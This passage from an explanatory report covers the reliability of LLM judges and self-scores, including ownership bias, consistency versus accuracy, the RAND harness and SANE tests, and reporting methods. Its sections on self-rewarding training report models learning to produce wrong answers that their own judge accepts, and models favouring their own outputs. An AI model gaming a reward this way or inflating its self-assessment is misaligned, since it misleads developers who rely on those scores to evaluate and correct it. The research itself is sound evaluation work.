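| The judge made the selection | True label | False label |
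| Another model made the selection | False label | True label |

The label changed the average score by 0.43 points, while the true source changed it by 0.02. This effect resembles the ownership bias in stated confidence. When the same ten models scored full research proposals from 1 to 10, the "own" label raised the overall score by 0.20 points but lowered the feasibility score by 0.12.

Ansari and colleagues found that revealing authorship by showing the models' names slightly weakened self-preference, by 0.09 places. But a model may not connect its own name with itself as readily as it responds to "your own". A developer who wants a fair self-score has good reason to leave phrases like "your own" out of the prompt.

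### Using human scores on a pair of equivalent questions

Self-bias is an unlikely explanation for a gap between two self-scores, because the model wrote both answers. If the self-bias is the same for both, subtracting the regression equation for one answer from the equation for the other removes it, along with the judge's severity. With $s$ and $s'$ for the self-scores and $h$ and $h'$ for the human scores, this leaves

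$$s - s' = b\,(h - h') + (e - e')$$

where $e$ and $e'$ are the remaining errors. Suppose human raters scored GPT-4 Turbo's two replies 8 and 3, and $b$ is 0.8. The expected gap is then 4 points, and only 1 of the 5 points between its scores needs another explanation. If the raters instead gave the replies 8 and 7, the expected gap is 0.8 points, and 4.2 are left over. The raters' estimate of the difference in quality is also what the half-gap bound needs when two answers aren't equally good.

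The raters should use the same criterion as the model and see the same question. The original request asked for statements to *evaluate* the question, and GPT-4 Turbo's reply about the woman complied, so a rater who saw that request might score the reply higher than one who saw only the question.

Raters need to read more pairs when the gap is smaller. If one rater's scores have a random error of 1 point (standard deviation), the difference between two averages of three raters has an error of about 0.8 points. With a single pair, three raters could therefore tell whether a five-point gap mostly reflects a real difference between the answers. For a typical gap of one point, they would have to score many pairs and average the differences.

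## What consistency does and does not show about LLM judges

People who use a model as a judge seldom have human ratings for most of the texts it scores, but they can easily measure whether it is consistent. They may then wrongly assume that a consistent judge is accurate.

### Stable scores can be wrong

Tiwari (2026), in *When Consistency Does Not Mean Reliability*, measured both properties on the same texts. A small version of GPT-2, an early language model, wrote three responses to each of 100 questions on facts, mathematics, reasoning, writing and following instructions. Nine people scored each response from 0 to 100. Two open models, run locally, then scored each response three times with the same scoring guide.

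| Measure | Llama 3 (8 billion parameters) | Qwen2.5 (7 billion) |
|---|---|---|
| Same score all three times | 97.3% | 92.3% |
| Correlation with average human score | 0.275 | 0.340 |
| Average distance from human score (points) | 27.7 | 18.6 |
| Average excess over human score (points) | 23.0 | 9.5 |

Llama was the more consistent judge but the less accurate. Its scores had a correlation of 0.275 with the human scores, which therefore account for only about 8% of the variation in Llama's scores. Lowering every Llama score by 23 points would bring its average down to the human average but would not improve its ranking of the responses. On mathematics, its ranking was almost unrelated to the human ranking, with a correlation of 0.026.

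The nine people's scores had an average pairwise correlation of 0.967, so disagreement among them can't explain these results. That correlation is surprisingly high for open-ended text, and the paper doesn't describe who the annotators were or what training they had. It also doesn't give the judges' temperature, and a setting near 0 could account for much of the repetition. The study shows that a judge can be consistent and inaccurate, but because both judges are small and dated, it doesn't show how often this happens with newer ones.

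*Toward Cultural Alignment* (2026) describes a similar case, in which a judge marked and categorised passages in AI-generated stories in five African languages. The researchers ran the judge three times and measured overlap with F1, which is 1 when two sets of marked passages match completely and 0 when they have nothing in common. For Hausa, F1 was 0.82 between runs, but between the judge and human annotators it was 0.08 when passages had to match exactly and 0.20 with credit for partial overlap. The annotators agreed with one another less than the judge's runs did, so disagreement among annotators may explain some of the mismatch.

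### What averaging repeated scores can fix

The obvious remedy for an unreliable judge is to have it score each answer several times and average the results. *LLM Judges as Raters* tested how much this helps in a pre-registered study, meaning the researcher fixed the hypotheses and analyses before collecting data. Twelve models graded 977 Brazilian essays, and 11 of them also graded 1,400 English essays. Each model graded each essay three times at temperature 0.7.

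The judges differed most in *severity*, the tendency to score above or below a reference. On the Brazilian scale of 0 to 1,000, Llama 3.3 averaged 30 points above the human reference and Claude Sonnet 4.6 averaged 189 points below it. Every judge's correlation with the human scores still fell between 0.47 and 0.56, because adding a constant to every score doesn't change a correlation. On the English essays, the averages of two trained human raters differed by at most 1% of the scale, while the most and least severe models were 15% to 33% apart. A range across 11 judges will usually be wider than a gap between two people, but on a matched measure the models' severity still varied 8 to 15 times as much as the human raters'.

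Averaging can't remove such an error. If a judge's long-run average for an essay is off by $b$, the variance between repeats is $\sigma^2$, and the researcher averages $k$ scores, then

$$\text{expected squared error} = b^2 + \frac{\sigma^2}{k}$$

Across the judges, repeated scores had a variance of 1,877, or a standard deviation of 43 points. Averaging three scores reduces this to 25 points, and averaging 100 reduces it to about 4, but averaging doesn't reduce Sonnet's 189-point error. Repeat noise made up only 7.8% of the total variance in the Brazilian scores, compared with 16.7% for severity and 14.3% for the judges' differing reactions to particular essays.

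Much of the noise came from the temperature setting. When the researcher reran a sample of the essays at temperature 0, the variance between repeats fell by 38% to 100%, depending on the judge, but average severity moved by no more than 9 points. A developer can therefore make a judge look far more consistent by lowering the temperature, with almost no effect on its largest error, severity.

The Brazilian human reference scores came from essay-correction websites, with no information about the raters, so nobody can be sure what the right scoring level is. The 219-point spread between the models doesn't depend on that level. In English, however, the wording of the scoring guide affected which judges were most severe, though it had much less effect in Portuguese.

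### Whether consistent judges are more accurate

Repeating a score is an easy test for a judge, and harder tests are more informative. In *Are We on the Right Way to Assessing LLM-as-a-Judge?*, Feng, Wang and colleagues (2025) had 13 models compare six answers to each of 650 questions, judging every pair of answers in both orders. They counted how often a judge failed to reverse its verdict when the order changed, and the fewest verdicts that would have to change to give a consistent ranking.

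If a judge places A above B, B above C, and C above A, at least one of those verdicts is wrong. Cycles like this therefore give a lower bound on the number of errors, much as half the gap between two scores given to equivalent questions is a lower bound on the larger error.

Judges that contradicted themselves more also made more errors. The researchers ranked the judges by inconsistency and by error, then compared the two rankings using *Spearman's correlation*, which is 1 when two rankings are identical and about 0 when they are unrelated. The correlation was 0.88 to 0.89 on questions from RewardBench 2, a benchmark with known preferences, and about 0.80 on a set of deliberately misleading answers with human labels.

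This is good evidence that contradictions can help someone choose between judges, but weaker evidence about any single judge's verdicts. The 13 models ranged from Llama 3.1 with 8 billion parameters to Gemini 2.5 Pro, and a more capable model may well be both more consistent and more accurate. A judge that always chose the longer answer would never contradict itself, even when the longer answer was worse.

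The test was also much harder when the answers were similar. Gemini 2.5 Pro gave conflicting verdicts on 7% of pairs when six different models had written the answers, and on 25% when one model had written all six. A model choosing among its own drafts is also comparing answers written by a single model.

#### The Judge Reliability Harness

*Judge Reliability Harness* describes an open-source program from the research organisation RAND that generates tests for a judge. Some tests change the text in ways that shouldn't affect the score, such as spacing, wording or length. In others, a model rewrites the text so that the correct verdict reverses. The researchers tested four judges, including GPT-4o and Gemini 2.5 Pro, on four benchmarks.

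On FORTRESS, a benchmark about national security and public safety, the judges averaged 83% on responses repeated without changes but only 50% on responses rewritten to reverse the verdict. The repeat test alone would have made them look much more reliable. But each test used about ten responses, so a single one could move a judge's result by about ten percentage points. Some rewrites may also have failed to reverse the verdict, although another model and a person checked them.

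The results on formatting are harder to interpret. The researchers conclude that formatting disrupts judges more than paraphrasing does. For student essays scored from 1 to 6, the average pass rates on the three formatting tests were 35%, 40% and 52.5%, compared with 60% for paraphrases. But essays repeated unchanged passed only 37.5% of the time, so formatting can't have caused most of those failures.

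The likely cause is that the harness counts a pass when the judge's score matches the benchmark's expected score, not the judge's own earlier score. A judge that always scored an essay one point too low would be perfectly consistent but fail every time. The pattern was also reversed on FORTRESS, where pass rates were higher for formatting than for paraphrasing.

#### SANE and its three checks

The harness applies the same short list of changes to every judge, whereas Ludwick and Hsiao built SANE to design tests for a particular criterion. Its AI agent, based on Claude Opus 5, reads the judge's instructions, code and some sample texts, works out what the judge should be able to detect, and then writes tests for it.

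One test for a toxicity judge starts with a neutral report on a neighbourhood energy programme. An agent then adds a sentence comparing the residents' association to "a daycare room" that needs large print and pictures. The sentence contains no swear words, but it is condescending, so the toxicity score should not fall.

A test can itself be wrong, so SANE checks three things:

1. Does the planned change, with its expected effect, suit the criterion?
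2. Does the new text actually make the planned change?
3. Does the expected relation between the scores hold for this particular text?

A test counts only if all three answers are yes. Ludwick and Hsiao applied the same checks to tests from the harness, which they ran without its optional human review.

| Share that passed | SANE | Harness |
|---|---|---|
| Suits the criterion | 81% | 71% |
| Makes the intended change, given the first | 71% | 86% |
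| Expected relation applies, given the first two | 99% | 99% |
| All three | 57% | 61% |

About four in ten candidate tests were unusable with either method. GPT-5.2 made these decisions by majority vote over three attempts, and no human checked them, so the true shares may differ.

The same checks would have helped the proverb study. Its questions about sayings that contradict "opposites attract" and "birds of a feather flock together" fail the second check because changing the proverb reverses the meaning. GPT-4 Turbo's answers fail the third check because it explained one proverb and asked a question about the other, and answers of such different quality shouldn't get equal scores.

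Ludwick and Hsiao then asked whether models that pass more of the tests are also more accurate. They had 11 models judge whether summaries were faithful to their sources, and ranked the models by how well their scores separated faithful from unfaithful summaries in 777 human-labelled examples. They also ranked the models by the share of tests passed. The Spearman correlation between the two rankings was 0.852 when the tests were SANE's and 0.100 when they were the harness's.

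The contrast is less certain than the two figures suggest. With 11 models, a rough 95% interval runs from 0.5 to 0.96 for SANE and from −0.5 to 0.7 for the harness. SANE also had 165 usable tests, while the harness had 55, and most models passed nearly all of the harness's tests, so a few tests could decide their order. Running SANE with only 55 tests would show how much of its advantage comes from having more tests. The result also covers only faithfulness.

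#### Tests that demand a different score

If 80 tests in a set of 100 require the score to stay the same, a judge that gives everything an 8 passes at least 80% of the set. The other 20 can expose it only if they require the score to change. SANE's toxicity test requires only that the score not fall, so a constant score passes. Requiring the score to rise by at least one point would catch the constant judge, as would the harness's reversed verdicts.

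Tests that require the score to change aren't enough on their own either. A judge that lowered its score for every edited text would pass every test in which the edit makes the text worse, and fail only those in which the edit should make no difference. A single pass rate doesn't show which of these faults a judge has, so researchers should report results for the two kinds of test separately.

A developer can test a model's scores for its own answers by editing those answers. Removing a necessary fact from a good answer, or inserting a mistake, should lower its score. The developer doesn't have to know the correct score, but someone should confirm that the edit made the answer worse.

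### When a model trains on its own scores

Scoring errors do more damage when the scores are also used as training rewards, because training makes the model more likely to produce whatever earned a high reward, including bad answers that the scorer overrates. Using a model's own scores as rewards is still attractive because it doesn't require human labels.

Simonds, Lopez and colleagues (2025), in *Self Rewarding Self Improving*, make the strongest case for training a model on its own judgments. They trained a 7-billion-parameter Qwen2.5 model on Countdown, a puzzle where the player combines given numbers to reach a target, and used the original version of the model as the judge. Checking a Countdown solution is much easier than finding one. With the best of four judging prompts, the model improved by about 20%, as much as when a program checked the answers.

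The same approach worked for integrals, even though the judge wrongly accepted about 10% of incorrect solutions and wrongly rejected about 10% of correct ones. After the model practised on problems it had written itself, its score on a university integration contest rose by 8% to 43%, just above GPT-4o's 42%.

But with the other three Countdown prompts, the model learned to produce wrong answers that the judge accepted. Its reward kept rising while its real performance suffered. Simonds and colleagues could tell which prompt had worked because a program could check the puzzles. A developer who relies on self-scores because no such program exists couldn't detect the problem this way.

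#### How wrong answers become more convincing

Zhou (2026), in *More Convincing, Not More Correct*, traced this failure step by step. A 4-billion-parameter Qwen3 model answered school mathematics problems in a format that suppressed its reasoning, which kept its accuracy near 20%. The model wrote four answers to each training question and judged them without seeing the correct answer. Training then made the answers it had accepted more likely than those it had rejected.

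After two rounds, the judge's acceptance rate had risen from 72% to 94%. Accuracy was still 20%.

Let $a$ be the accuracy, $f$ the share of wrong answers the judge accepts and $m$ the share of correct answers it rejects. The excess of the acceptance rate over the accuracy is

$$(1-a)f - am$$

Training can increase the excess by raising the acceptance rate $f$ without making any answer correct. The excess can't be larger than $1-a$, where $a$ is accuracy, so it must be small for a model that is usually right. At 20% accuracy the limit is 0.80, and Zhou measured 0.735. In a run where the model reasoned before answering, accuracy was about 84% and the excess was only 0.086. When the rewards came from an answer key instead of the judge, accuracy rose by three points and the acceptance rate barely changed relative to accuracy.

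The new mistakes also raised the share of wrong answers that other models accepted, from 48% to 57% for a Llama judge and from 76% to 92% for a Gemma judge. Agreement among judges offers little protection when they all accept the same kind of mistake. Even a rule that required the Qwen, Llama and Gemma judges all to accept an answer let through 55% of the wrong ones.

Making the judge write down its own answer before using the one it was judging worked much better. It then accepted about 1% of wrong answers, down from 72% when it was only told to recompute the answer. The method requires a judge that can solve the problems itself, and this one could solve 93% of them. In a test on computer programs, the method made the smallest judge worse. It also requires answers that can be checked for a match, so it doesn't apply directly to explanations of a proverb.

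#### The same failure without training

Choosing the highest-scoring draft also favours wrong drafts that the judge overrates. Zhou had a 1.7-billion-parameter model write 16 programs for each of 120 coding problems and judge them itself. With one program per problem, the share the judge accepted was 20 percentage points higher than the share that passed the hidden tests. When the judge chose the best of 16, the gap grew to 59 points, while the share that passed rose only from 27% to 29%.

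A larger set of drafts is more likely to include a good answer, but also a bad one that the judge scores too highly. The self-score of the winning draft is therefore a poor estimate of its quality. Self-scores can still help choose drafts, as they did for DeepSeek's specially trained proof writer, but developers should use a separate measure to check whether the chosen drafts are better.

#### Consistency as a training signal

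Some training methods avoid written scores and reward answers that match the majority of the model's own attempts. *When Self-Belief Misleads* (2026) reports that a model trained this way improved at first and then deteriorated quickly. Before the decline, the majority answers had become less and less accurate, so each round of training reinforced more mistakes. Excluding the wrong majority answers stabilised training, which is strong evidence that they caused the decline, but identifying them requires the correct answers.

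*How Far Can Unsupervised RLVR Scale LLM Training?* (2026) compares five rewards based on a model's confidence or on majority votes, and finds that such rewards eventually fail whatever the training settings. Majority voting was among the slowest to degrade. In another failure, the model became confident and wrote answers that were too short.

To explain why an error rate of 10% did so little harm in the integration experiment, *Wrong Votes, Right Gradients* (2026) proposes looking at whether the errors across a batch of training examples have a shared component. Scattered errors can largely cancel, while a shared error pushes the model in the same direction every time. According to *Breaking the Self-Confirming Loop* (2025), errors in self-generated rewards are often shared, because they depend on the model's own confidence and can lean towards rewarding too much or too little.

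Other researchers use consistency to filter the rewards. *CREAM* (2024) limits training to pairs of answers that successive versions of the model rank in the same order. *Self-Consistency of the Internal Reward Models Improves Self-Rewarding Language Models* (2025) keeps only pairs on which a model's written judgments agree with the preferences implied by its token probabilities, and reports better results than training without the filter. *ConsistRM* (2026) instead makes consistency part of the reward for training a judge, and outperformed the other methods in its tests without human labels.

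These gains are plausible, because removing contradictory rewards removes some wrong ones. But this kind of filter keeps every mistake the model makes consistently, and a reward for consistency may strengthen them. It is safer to reward the model when its self-score matches a separately trained verifier's, as Shao and colleagues did.

### When a self-score is useful

Self-scores are most useful for deciding which answers a person should read first. Suppose a model has written 1,000 answers, 200 of them wrong, and a reviewer has time to read 200. A random 200 would include about 40 wrong answers. If the 200 with the lowest self-scores include 80, the reviewer finds twice as many with almost no extra work. But 120 of the 800 unread answers, or 15%, are still wrong, so the scores are much less useful for approving answers that nobody reads.

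The reviewer should also read a random sample of high-scoring answers to estimate how many mistakes the scores miss. Without that sample, the number stays unknown, the same problem as with the unchecked pairs in the proverb study. A gap between the scores for two equivalent questions can also flag an answer for review, if the gap is larger than the variation from repeating the same question. A small gap is no reason to skip an answer that would otherwise be reviewed.

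### When someone else should do the scoring

A second model avoids the ownership effect and some self-bias, but it may make many of the same mistakes. Tiwari's two judges correlated with each other at 0.53, more strongly than either did with the human scores. Feng and colleagues found that combining three different models reduced contradictions by 2% to 15% compared with the best of the three. Debates among several copies of one model gave worse results in most of their tests. Having the judge write its scoring criteria once per question and then apply them to every pair reduced conflicting verdicts by 16%.

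For questions with a definite answer, a capable model that solves the problem first is a better judge than one that only reads the proposed solution. For other questions, the developer needs human scores from the same task to check the judge against. Haldar and Hockenmaier found that judges' agreement with human labels varied greatly between datasets, so high agreement on one dataset isn't enough to show that a judge will be reliable on another.

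A person should make the decision when a score alone would determine whether someone passes. In the essay audit, the researcher set a pass mark of 600 points. Amazon's Nova Lite, the most severe of the cheap judges, failed 56% of all essays when the human reference passed them. Correcting its average severity with 100 human-scored essays cut this to 10%, but it then passed another 16% that should have failed, so it was still wrong on about one essay in four.

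Human judgment has limits too. When Feng and colleagues showed different people the same pair in opposite orders, the verdicts conflicted for 33% of the difficult pairs. This figure measures disagreement between people, not one person's inconsistency, but it is a good reason to use more than one rater.

### What to report with a judge's results

The share of answers that a judge accepts is not the share that are correct. *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* (2025) recommends estimating two rates from a sample with human labels: the share of correct answers the judge accepts ($q_1$, its *sensitivity*) and the share of wrong answers it rejects ($q_0$, its *specificity*). If $p$ is the share it accepts overall, the estimated accuracy is

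$$\hat{\theta} = \frac{p + q_0 - 1}{q_0 + q_1 - 1}$$

The denominator is 1 for a perfect judge and 0 for one that guesses. When it is small, a slight error in $p$ causes a large error in the estimate.

Fiedler (2026), in *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation*, warns against measuring these rates on one model's answers and applying them to another's. In this made-up example, the judge rejects fewer of model A's mistakes than of model B's.

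| | Model A | Model B |
|---|---|---|
| True accuracy | 80% | 85% |
| Correct answers accepted | 95% | 95% |
| Wrong answers rejected | 40% | 70% |
| All answers accepted | 88% | 85% |
| Accuracy estimated with A's rates | 80% | 72% |
| Accuracy estimated with each model's own rates | 80% | 85% |

Model B is better, but the raw results put A ahead by about 3 points. Correcting both with A's rates increases A's false lead to 8 points. Fiedler found this kind of reversal with real answers to biology questions. In that study, one judge's denominator was 0.09 for a Gemma model's answers and 0.38 for a Qwen model's. By the same reasoning, a developer who wants to correct self-scores should measure the rates on the model's own answers.

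A useful report therefore gives both rates with their margins of error, or the average error and the correlation with human scores if the judge uses a scale. It also gives the exact model version, the full prompt, the scale, the temperature and the number of repeats. Alongside these figures, it gives separate consistency results for unchanged texts, harmless rewordings and changes that should alter the score.

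The model version matters because an update can change the scoring scale. Claude Sonnet 4.6 scored the same Brazilian essays 133 points lower on average than Sonnet 4.5. Anyone tracking a class across that update would have seen a large drop in scores even if the students' writing hadn't changed.

### What a reworded-question check costs

An ordinary self-score takes two calls to the model, one for the answer and one for the score. The number of calls a fuller check needs depends on how much the developer wants to learn from a gap between scores.

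| Procedure for one question | Answer calls | Scoring calls | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| One answer, scored once | 1 | 1 | 2 |
| One answer, scored three times | 1 | 3 | 4 |
| Two wordings, each answer scored under its own | 2 | 2 | 4 |
| Two wordings, both answers scored under both | 2 | 4 | 6 |
| The same, with each score repeated three times | 2 | 12 | 14 |

The third procedure can reveal a gap but not explain it. The fourth separates the effect of the question from the difference between the answers, and the last also measures how much scores vary across repeated runs. It takes extra work to write the second wording and check that it means the same as the first.

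The fullest check adds 12,000 calls for 1,000 questions. The essay audit made 110,571 calls for about $460, or 0.4 cents each, and Feng and colleagues estimate that 19,500 comparisons with an inexpensive model cost less than $7. At those prices, the extra calls would cost about $4 to $50, though long answers or models that reason at length would cost more. A sample of 100 questions is often enough to learn how much a model's scores depend on wording, and checking it costs a tenth as much.

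Human scores are expensive, but a developer may need only a few to correct a judge's severity. In the essay audit, this correction reduced a judge's typical error from 191 points to 167 with ten human-scored essays, 162 with 30 and 160 with 100.
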